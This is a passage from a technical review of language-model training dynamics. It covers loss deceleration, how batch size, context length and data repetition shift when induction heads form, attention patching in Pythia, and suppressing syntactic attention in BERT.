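Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied a different change in the loss curve, which they call loss deceleration. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps each. If both the loss and the number of steps are on logarithmic axes, each curve consists of two nearly straight lines, a steep one followed by a much flatter one. After the bend, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

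$$L_T = L_d \left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d},$$

where $t_d$ is the step at the bend, $L_d$ is the loss there, and $r_d$ is the slope of the flatter line. Before the bend, each doubling of the number of steps lowered the loss by 11 to 15 per cent. Afterwards, the gain was much smaller, as these four models show:

| Model | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Fall in loss per doubling afterwards | Final loss |
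|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 78 million | 5,900 | 3.38 | 1.4% | 3.15 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 2.4% | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 3.6% | 2.03 |

Larger models reach a lower loss before they slow down, and they slow down less. The OLMo figures are not strictly comparable, because that model had a different training set-up.

The loss keeps falling slowly through the long flat part of the curve, and no large drop follows, though on ordinary axes this part could be mistaken for a plateau. The smallest model's loss fell by less than 0.2 in the last 98 per cent of its training.

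Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which updates that improve the predictions of some tokens make others worse. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints, they measure destructive interference as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.2. The changes add up to −0.2 and their sizes add up to 0.8, so $D$ is 0.75, which means three quarters of the movement has cancelled out. If every token improves, $D$ is zero.

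The change in the average loss equals the average size of the individual changes multiplied by $1 - D$, so progress can slow because the individual changes shrink or because more of them cancel out. During deceleration, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. Over the same period, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make progress ten times slower. The model's predictions were still changing a lot, but the changes largely cancelled out.

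This arithmetic shows where the slowdown arises but not why the tokens come into conflict. Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to gradients that increasingly pointed in opposite directions for different tokens. They also considered whether updates were overshooting as the loss surface got sharper, but sharpness peaked and started to fall before deceleration. They did not test whether reducing the conflict directly would remove the bend.

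In larger models, gradient conflict was higher on average across parameters, but more parameters had low conflict. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more directions in which many tokens can improve together. This would explain the faster progress after the bend.

Changing the optimizer changed when the bend occurred. A 144-million-parameter model reached it at about step 5,650 with the usual version of Adam and step 1,570 with Muon, at a similar loss. After the bend, however, the Muon run was unstable and improved more slowly.

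*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account of the same change from fast to slow progress. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, the relative sizes of these values stopped changing much at about the time progress slowed, even though the matrices kept changing. In the smallest model this happened at around step 1,000. The paper proposes that as weights grow, an update of the same size changes their proportions less.

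The striking synchrony doesn't establish which change causes the other, and the theory covers only one layer with a single attention head. It is also hard to tell what the theory predicts, because Zhang and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate helps by tightening the limit on changes to the singular values, while weight decay, which keeps weights small, helps by loosening it.

Deceleration may be connected to attention. Mircea and colleagues compared models trained on sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The models trained on longer sequences had a lower training loss only after the bend, and the advantage disappeared when all the models were given sequences of the same length. The models apparently began to benefit from distant tokens at about this time, which was about 2 to 3 billion tokens into training for the main set of models. One would expect induction heads to have formed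 by then, but the researchers did not look for them.

### Telling the causes apart

Changing the learning rate can help distinguish two of the explanations. Suppose researchers resume training from a checkpoint on a plateau with half the learning rate. If the original rate was too high for the sharpness, the loss should start to fall sooner. If attention is slowly growing away from a saddle point, the rest of the plateau should last longer, about twice as long under plain gradient descent.

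Researchers can recognise a partial solution most easily when they can calculate its loss in advance, as in the Markov task. In natural text, the total loss combines too many skills for this, so they have to compare the model's predictions with those of a simpler rule.

Destructive interference is a less specific sign. If the average gradient is zero but the gradients of individual examples are not, those gradients must cancel out, so a network stuck at a partial solution could also have a high $D$. The shape of the loss curve is more informative, because deceleration does not end in a sudden drop.

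| Cause | Typical sign | What would shorten or prevent it | Is attention involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention starts near a saddle point | Attention to useful positions grows before the loss drops | Better starting attention | Yes |
| Partial solution | Loss or predictions match a simpler rule | In the Markov task, data on which the simpler rule is useless | Yes in the Markov task; corpus n-gram phases also occur without it |
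| Learning rate too high for the sharpness | Flat loss, often with spikes, near the end of a short warmup | Longer warmup or a lower peak rate | Not specifically |
| Conflict between examples | Changes in the loss on different tokens cancel out; slow progress continues | No direct remedy tested; larger models slow down less | Not specifically |

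## Does the data set the length of the plateau in the same way?

If the same mechanism delays induction heads on synthetic tasks and in pretraining, a change to the data should move their onset in the same direction in both. Researchers have measured the effects of sequence length and repetition in both settings, and the results mostly disagree. Longer sequences greatly lengthen the plateau in synthetic key-value recall, but language models with longer contexts need fewer training steps to form induction heads. Repetition shortens the plateau in recall, whereas in text it mainly affects how fast the heads strengthen once they start to form.

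### What changes the plateau in key-value recall

Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau in key-value recall lengthens much faster with the number of pairs than with vocabulary size. They suggest that vocabulary size matters less because residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged, already handle most of the conversion from retrieved value to output.

They also tested two kinds of repetition. With in-context repetition, the key to look up appears several times in the same sequence. With cross-sample repetition, two particular tokens appear as the query more often than the others across the training data. In-context repetition shortened the plateau by up to a factor of four and cross-sample repetition by up to a factor of two, even on test sequences without repetition.

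The saddle account explains both effects. In the simplified regression layer, with sequence length $L$ and token dimension $d$, a relevant token that appears $r$ times gets $r$ times as much attention from the start, and the plateau becomes $r$ times shorter. Suppose instead that the relevant token is the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The plateau then scales as

$$T_{\text{plateau}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{d}\,L}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

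The output weights learn to handle the special vector first, and attention can start growing before they have learned the rest. With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the plateau is about a quarter as long as without repetition.

Repetition can also teach the wrong rule. If the query appears several times in a sequence, a model can answer by choosing the most frequent value, which doesn't work when every key appears once. Models trained with a lot of repetition learned their training data sooner but did worse on sequences without repetition.

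### A formula for natural text

Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length are enough to predict the onset in language models. Most of their own runs trained a two-layer model on English web text from the CC100 corpus. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context length fixed at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16.

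Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. That left 15 runs of the small model, to which they added 14 runs of larger models and six Pythia models. If $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length, the number of steps $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ at the onset are approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

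For six settings, they trained three models each with different random seeds. The table compares the average onset in those runs with the formula:

| Batch size | Context length | Steps at onset | Steps by the formula | Tokens at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
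| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The formula's prediction is within a factor of 1.6 of the observed onset in every row, although the onset in tokens varies twentyfold. Across all 35 runs, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts are a number of steps multiplied by $B \times C$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. Even a rule that put the onset at the same step in every run would produce a strong correlation. Predicting the number of steps is a harder test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the runs and predicted the steps for the rest, it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation, depending on which runs they left out.

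### Checking the formula against Pythia and OLMo

For Pythia, with $B = 1024$ and $C = 2048$, the formula gives

$$N = 573{,}800 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 573{,}800 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens},$$

or about step 390. This is earlier than the observed transition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and in all of them induction heads appeared between the same two checkpoints. At 1.07 billion tokens the best prefix-matching score was still 0.019, and at 2.1 billion it was 0.93. The models' behaviour changed just as sharply. At the first checkpoint, having seen a random sequence once lowered the loss on its second copy by only 0.02 nats, and at the next it lowered the loss by 9.7 nats.

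How onset is defined explains little of the gap. Aoyama and colleagues define it as the first bend in the score's curve, which comes before the steepest rise. But the score was near zero at 1.07 billion tokens, so the bend probably came later. They also fitted the formula to three other measures, including how often the model correctly completes a repeated sequence. For Pythia, the four versions predict onsets between about 0.7 and 0.95 billion tokens, which are all too early.

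The public checkpoints are too far apart to locate the bend more precisely. A flat line followed by a rising one fits the scores equally well wherever the lines meet between the two checkpoints, so the true onset could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 times the predicted token count. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) dealt with the same problem by retraining the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

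A more likely reason is that the benefit of processing more tokens per step levels off. In the table, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cuts the number of steps by 70 per cent, but raising it to 512 cuts the number by only another 16 per cent. A power law doesn't capture this. If the onset stayed near 810 steps for even larger batches, it would come at about 1.7 billion tokens in Pythia, which is between the two checkpoints.

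The formula fits OLMo less well. OLMo trained on about 4.2 million tokens per step, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula puts the onset at 1.3 billion tokens, well before the first public checkpoint. Howe found that at 8 billion tokens the first generation of OLMo gained only 0.71 nats from having seen a random sequence before, and that it passed Howe's threshold of 2 nats by 12 billion. Even a levelling off at 810 steps would put the onset at only 3.4 billion tokens.

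The learning rate might account for some of this delay. OLMo's learning-rate warmup lasts about 8 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model and 21 billion in the 7-billion-parameter model. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all their own runs, and their formula has no term for it. In small transformers trained on a synthetic language, Howe found that halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between previous-token heads forming and induction heads forming. Batch size and context length predict the onset well among similarly trained models, but the formula's predictions can be off by a large factor when the training schedule changes.

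### Why a longer context has opposite effects

Doubling the number of pairs in the recall task multiplies the number of steps on the plateau by 4.8. Doubling the context length for text reduces the number of steps by about 35 per cent, according to the formula for text.

When training is measured in tokens instead of steps, the effects in text and in the recall task have the same direction but very different sizes. A text model with twice the context length needs about 30 per cent more tokens to reach the onset. In the recall task, where each sequence is also twice as long, the model needs more than nine times as many tokens.

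Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three effects of a longer context:

- The model sees more tokens in each step, which makes the gradient more accurate.
- Natural text contains more repeated pairs of tokens within each sequence.
- Retrieval becomes harder, because the matching token is further away and has more competitors.

They argue that the first two effects dominate in their language models, while the recall task mainly shows the third. The difference in how the models are trained supports this. A language model predicts a token at every position, so doubling the context length doubles the number of predictions in each step. The recall task has only one question per sequence, so a longer sequence adds distractors but no questions.

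The formula suggests that longer contexts help mostly because they increase the number of tokens per step. If researchers double the context length and halve the batch size, the number of tokens per step stays constant, and the number of steps is multiplied by $2^{0.37 - 0.62}$, or 0.84. With the average exponents from the runs with three seeds, the factor is about 0.92. Most of the 35 per cent reduction therefore disappears, although a small advantage for longer contexts may remain.

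If harder retrieval also matters in text, it should eventually outweigh the other effects as contexts grow. Aoyama and colleagues saw a hint of this in runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of 64 to 4,096 tokens, where the onset came later at very large context lengths. They don't know whether harder retrieval caused this reversal or whether the reversal would occur in other settings. A clean test would move the repeated pairs further apart while keeping the number of pairs and the number of tokens per step fixed.

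### Repetition in natural text

The second effect on the list, more repeated pairs, is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same study. Aoyama and colleagues cut their corpus into chunks and selected them to vary the share with at least one repeated pair, keeping batch size and context length fixed. Raising the share made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no statistically significant effect on the onset. If repetition doesn't move the onset, the extra repeated pairs in longer contexts can't explain why it comes earlier.

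The experiment doesn't exclude a moderate effect, though. Runs with more repetition tended to have an earlier onset (rank correlation −0.64), but there were too few runs to rule out chance. When only 30 per cent of the chunks contained a repeated pair, induction heads didn't form at all.

The choice of criterion also exaggerates the contrast with the recall task. Zucchet and colleagues count the steps until accuracy reaches a threshold, which depends on both when accuracy starts to improve and how fast it improves. Suppose a score bends upward at step 3,000 and reaches 0.5 at step 4,000. If the rise were half as steep, the score would reach 0.5 at step 5,000, a delay of 1,000 steps by the threshold criterion, even though the bend would still be at step 3,000. The threshold in the recall task is only 5 per cent, so the choice of criterion probably explains only part of a fourfold difference,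 but nobody has applied the same criterion to both.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the repetition in Pythia's own training data. They retrained models of 14 to 160 million parameters and estimated how each training sample affected an induction head. If $\theta_h$ are the head's parameters, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and $f$ measures how well the head does its job, the influence of the sample is

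$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} \mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The influence is positive if training on the sample pushes the head's parameters in a direction that improves the head. The most influential samples were highly repetitive. Many were XML, LaTeX or program code, and some were meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters.

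Chen and colleagues then retrained the models over the period when induction heads form. Duplicating the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the data, made the heads form sooner, and removing those samples delayed or weakened them. Duplicating or removing random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores with either intervention.

Repetition in real pretraining data therefore affects when induction heads form, in the direction expected from the recall task. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as a change in the rate of formation, which fits the change in slope that Aoyama and colleagues found. When Chen and colleagues added artificial repetitive samples modelled on the influential ones, the effect was modest. By the end of the intervention, induction scores were 10 to 16 per cent higher than in unchanged runs. However, the interventions began shortly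 before the heads formed, so they don't show what extra repetition from the first step would do.

No particular part of the data triggered the transition. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and those from 400 steps earlier or 500 steps later worked about as well as those from the window when the heads were forming. The scores kept rising even when the model learned from only 5 per cent of the samples in that window. This fits the saddle account, in which a circuit builds up slowly from a weak but steady signal, but other kinds of gradual learning would produce the same results.

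### How much repetition do induction heads need?

Repetition can also determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that came after them before. Take this sequence, treating each word as a token:

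`to be or not to be that is`

Two of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.25. The second "to" is again followed by "be", but the second "be" is followed by "that" instead of "or". The reliability is therefore 0.5.

To vary the two numbers separately, they generated sequences of 64 tokens in which each token followed the previous one about as often as in CC100. They then imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence and trained 60 models, one for each combination. Induction heads formed only above a fairly clear boundary. If $P_A$ is the frequency, the reliability needed is approximately

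$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}.$$

At a repetition frequency of 0.5, a reliability of about 0.2 is enough for induction heads to form. At 0.1, the reliability has to be about 0.37, and at 0.01 about 0.89. When the reliability was only 0.1, induction heads never formed, however often tokens repeated. A few reliable repeats therefore help induction heads form more than many unreliable ones, even if the total number of repeated pairs is the same.

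This boundary doesn't transfer directly to natural text. In the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on, stretches of 2,048 tokens have an average frequency of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.56, well above the boundary. In CC100, stretches of 1,024 tokens have a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, below the 0.21 that the formula requires. Yet models trained on CC100 with that context length still formed induction heads.

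Uneven repetition is a plausible reason. In the generated sequences, every token was equally likely to be in a repeated pair. In natural text, a common word such as "the" is followed by many different words, which lowers the average reliability, but the first part of an unusual name is almost always followed by the rest. A model could learn to copy from such names even if the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether their uniform rates are a reasonable approximation of language.

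Pythia forms induction heads later than a formula based mainly on CC100 predicts, even though Pythia's training data is much more repetitive than CC100. If repetition moved the onset as much as it does in the recall task, Pythia should form them earlier than predicted. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be decisive, but it shows no sign of a fourfold speed-up.

In their last experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated data from artificial tables of which token follows which. When repetition was frequent and reliable, induction heads formed whenever the next token depended on the current one. Other features mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and the tokens also fell into categories with similar neighbours. Most recall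 tasks have neither feature, and their repetition is perfectly reliable because the key to look up always has the same value as before.

### A rare skill mixed into ordinary text

Natural text, unlike a synthetic task, trains some skills far more often than others. It trains induction heads often, since about 40 per cent of the tokens in a 2,048-token stretch of the Pile complete a pair that appeared earlier in the stretch. Many other skills are useful only in an occasional sentence.

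Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, studied one of these rarer skills: comparing two entities, as in whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text mixed with different amounts of comparison sentences. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from three things: which country the training data had mentioned more often, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They measured each one's importance by how much worse their predictions became without it.

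At first, the models chose the country that appeared more often in the training data. Later they tended to choose whichever came first, or whichever came last. Only some of them went on to choose the larger country:

| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
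| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Temporary | Appears around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | Absent | Appears within 1,000 steps |

The two early rules are partial solutions. With more relevant data, the model replaces the second with the correct rule sooner, much as stronger signals shorten plateaus on synthetic tasks. Chan and colleagues interpret the failures at low densities as evidence of a threshold, below which the correct rule doesn't reduce the loss enough for the model to learn it. But the study tested only four densities with a fixed amount of training, so the models trained at a density of 0.01 per cent might have learned the comparison eventually.

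The first phase had the same timing at every density because it comes from the surrounding text. In natural text, a few countries account for most mentions. When Chan and colleagues selected text and generated comparison sentences so that all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase nearly vanished and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. In the Markov task of Edelman and colleagues, transformers likewise learned to count pairs sooner when the data made single-token counts useless. The explanation isn't certain for the country experiment, since selecting text by country also changes its topics and gives the model more practice with rarely mentioned countries.

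In the recall task, by contrast, cross-sample repetition (using some tokens more often than others) made learning faster. The lookup rule in that task is the same for every key, so practice with two common keys helps with all the rest. Comparing countries requires a separate fact about each one, so extra practice with France doesn't teach a model the size of Luxembourg. Uneven frequencies may therefore help models learn general rules faster but slow down how quickly they learn facts. This would also explain why a few very common tokens helped induction heads form near the boundary in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments.

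The order of the phases was similar in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which trained without added comparison sentences. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent one is usually wrong. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got beyond choosing by position, while the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models learned the comparison, and the largest learned it first. Chan and colleagues didn't change the OLMo-2 training data, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models whose data they did change.

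### Structure beyond neighbouring tokens

Natural text has a layered structure, with themes and grammar that connect distant words, while many synthetic tasks have only simple relations between tokens. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue that induction heads form because of this layered structure.

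They first trained small transformers on two artificial data sources. In the layered source, each sequence had a hidden theme that influenced a hidden state for each segment. Certain tokens depended on both, so a model could predict them better by inferring the theme from earlier segments. The flat source had the same segments and similar token frequencies but no theme. Induction scores rose substantially only on the layered data.

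A larger experiment compared two artificial corpora with a similar vocabulary. One was generated from a fixed table that gave the probability of each token after every short sequence of tokens. The other was generated from a grammar that built documents out of segments, sentences, subjects, verbs and objects. Induction heads never formed on the table-based corpus, but they appeared abruptly at around step 6,000 on the grammar-based one, where the score followed a curve similar to that of OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text. The model learned a simpler part of the grammar earlier, since it knew which tokens could legally come next by about step 4,000.

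The two corpora differ in how much distant context helps prediction, as well as in layered structure, which Rohweder and colleagues consider the only relevant difference. In the grammar-based corpus, each document has its own set of common words, so the earlier part of a document helps to predict the rest. In the table-based corpus, the last few tokens contain everything a model can use, so induction heads would be useless there with or without a grammar.

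Other experiments suggest that induction heads can form without a grammar. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on simple Markov chains, where each sequence had its own transition probabilities, and the models formed induction heads. Howe trained two-layer transformers on a language with one fixed table of token pairs. All 30 models learned to use repetition when the sequences also contained repeated passages, but none of the ten trained without those passages formed an induction head.

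In all of these data sources, the context contains information the model couldn't have stored in its parameters beforehand. Layered structure is one way to provide that information, and probably an important one in natural language. Rohweder and colleagues compared data with and without this structure but didn't vary its strength, so we don't know whether it also affects how long the plateau lasts.

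## Is learning attention the bottleneck in real language models?

Changing the training data affects every part of a network, so shifting an onset this way doesn't reveal which part caused the delay. Changing the attention is a more direct test. Gopalani and Hu shortened a plateau on a synthetic task by doing this, and Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys to make the induction bump occur earlier in tiny language models. Similar experiments on larger models and other abilities give mixed results. Attention often seems to be the last missing component of an ability, but models that learn attention patterns sooner don't always end up better.

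### Four abilities in fifty training runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. They tested four abilities, mostly with a single prompt for each:

| Ability | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string, then the same string without its last token | The missing token |
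| In-context repetition | Text containing "attention", then later "atten" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away | "Mary" |

An ability counts as having emerged once the correct token is the model's most probable continuation. If $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the correct token and $p_t$ the model's prediction after $t$ training steps, the point of emergence is

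$$t_{\text{em}} = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\,\}.$$

Baherwani and colleagues estimated it as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before. To search for that checkpoint, they assumed that a model that answers correctly at one checkpoint also does so at all later ones, which held when they checked.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying prompt, but some of the smaller models never did. Among the models that succeeded, the point in training when they learned it varied a lot between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average. These runs can't show whether the starting weights or the order of the data caused the variation.

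The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass-or-fail score didn't create the jump. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the change could still have taken hundreds of steps.

### Moving attention maps to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the last unsuccessful one. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and saved each head's attention map. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's map with the saved one:

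$$\mathrm{head} = A_{\text{after}}\, V_{\text{before}}$$

The values $V$, the feedforward parts and the output layer still came from the earlier checkpoint. This technique is called patching. They measured how much each patch changed the probability of the correct token, then patched the 16 heads with the largest effects at the same time.

With all 16 maps patched in, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. Patching fewer heads helped less, so the ability didn't depend on a single head. On the copying prompt, two of the selected heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head had gone from putting a lot of its attention on "John" to putting most of it on "Mary".

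The rest of the earlier checkpoint could evidently produce the right answer when given the right attention. The saddle account predicts this, since in that account the output weights learn before attention does. The result is also the best evidence so far that this order applies to several abilities in models trained on natural text.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure the result. With many heads to choose from, some will raise the right answer's probability for reasons specific to that prompt. A stricter test would choose the heads with one set of prompts and patch them on another. They did check how much the selected heads overlapped between copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. Two prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, which is 4.7 times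 the overlap expected by chance, but the number ranged from 2 in one run to 10 in another. Patching 16 heads in a 70-million-parameter model would also be a large change, because that is a third of all its heads.

Baherwani and colleagues also excluded attention sinks, which are heads that attend to the first token. Many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into sinks. They discarded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, which, judging by the chance levels they report, left between about 120 and 270 of the 384 heads in a 410-million-parameter model. The remaining patterns are easier to understand, but part of the improvement during training may come from heads that stop interfering with the others. If so, finding the right token is only part of what attention has to learn.

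Because the two checkpoints are adjacent, the experiment shows which part the model learned last, which may not be the part that took longest to learn. The earlier checkpoint had already had thousands of steps to develop useful values and feedforward parts. Patching the same maps into much earlier checkpoints would show how long those other parts had been ready.

An attention map also depends on hidden states from the layers below, so the saved maps reflect some of what those layers had learned since the earlier checkpoint. Gopalani and Hu's weight transplants separated these contributions better.

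### Synthetic tasks with known attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues then used two synthetic tasks where they knew which positions mattered. In the linear-map task, 16 random bits are followed by 16 outputs. Each output is the parity of three particular inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each output's three positions stay the same throughout a training run, so the network has to learn them.

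A one-layer transformer learned the outputs in abrupt steps separated by long plateaus. During one drop in the loss, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads switched from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the correct positions for one output. Other seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the network learned almost immediately.

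The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With 8 inputs, the network could learn the task however many of them each output depended on. With 32, the network almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. The number of combinations also peaks at half the inputs. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and one way to choose all 16.

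Finding the right attention pattern is probably harder in parity tasks than in natural text. If the output is the parity of three random bits, knowing two of them doesn't help predict it, so a partly correct pattern brings no benefit. In the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, a little more attention to the relevant token already improves the prediction. Many patterns in text are presumably more like this regression task than like parity.

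The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each sequence follows one of 256 rules, which the network has to infer from the earlier rows. With four colours, random guessing gives a loss of about 1.39, and Baherwani and colleagues measured the plateau's length as the number of training steps until the loss fell below 1.3.

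Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with rows of 512 cells no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, however long the rows were. The number of rules usually didn't affect the plateau, but it did affect how hard the task was to learn fully.

They kept the number of tokens per step fixed when comparing row lengths, which separates the difficulty of retrieval from the benefit of larger batches. Longer contexts still delayed learning, as in key-value recall. With tokens per step held constant, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to natural text instead predicts slightly earlier learning for longer contexts.

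One reason may be that both of these tasks need positional patterns, in which the positions to attend to are the same in every sequence. Baherwani and colleagues warn that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently. In their experiments, MLP-Mixer, an architecture that mixes positions through fixed learned weights, learned the linear maps about ten times faster than a transformer. But fixed weights couldn't implement an induction head, because the position it must attend to changes from one text to the next.

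### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed attention during training on natural text, rather than after training, as patching does. They used BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Its loss drops steeply for 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, some attention heads begin to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link verbs to their objects, for example, and another nouns to their adjectives. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "These patients do respect himself".

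To control this syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Bigl(\max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\Bigr)$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words, and each maximum is the largest attention weight that any head puts on that connection. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds, with prediction loss first and accuracy on the grammar test second:

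| Syntactic attention | After 100,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77; 74% | 1.55; 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02; 67% | 1.76; 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75; 75% | 1.55; 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39; 74% | 2.17; 77% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the usual transitions in attention and grammar didn't clearly occur. This is strong evidence that grammatical ability depends on this kind of attention, or on something closely tied to it. Observation alone would not have revealed the connection, because among 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention had neither lower loss nor better grammar.

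Suppression also produced a different transition. The loss began to fall faster at around step 6,000, earlier than the usual drop, as the suppressed models got better at using distant words. For a while, they did better than normal models. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which a model learns sooner when the syntactic one is unavailable.

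The effect of brief suppression is especially hard to explain with the saddle account alone. If syntactic attention just grew from a small starting value, holding it back for 3,000 steps should delay it. Instead, it appeared earlier and rose more sharply once the penalty ended. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had meanwhile learned other associations that made syntactic attention easier to acquire. After longer suppression, however, the sharp rise never happened, and models did worst when the penalty ended during the alternative transition. The gain from brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

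Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training improved the loss at first but made it much worse later. On a synthetic task, Gopalani and Hu could strengthen exactly the attention that the solution needs. But in natural text, a word's grammatical neighbours are only some of the words that help predict it, and a permanent reward keeps attention on them even when other words would be more useful.

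### When slower attention learning helps

A more recent experiment slowed attention learning in models that predict the next token. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, trained 20-layer models with 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Early in training, they cut the learning rate of the query and key weights in the upper ten layers to a quarter, then restored it about 4 per cent of the way through, once heads in the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token.

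Averaged over three seeds, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 26.8 to 26.3. The modified models also needed 13 per cent fewer tokens to match the normal models' final loss. In a separate comparison, halving the learning rate for all the weights raised perplexity to 31.4, so slower training in general doesn't explain the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues argue that upper layers normally settle on attention patterns too early, while the features they rely on are still changing. A sharp pattern is difficult to correct because of the softmax. If a token receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention, a small increase in its score $z$ changes that share at the rate

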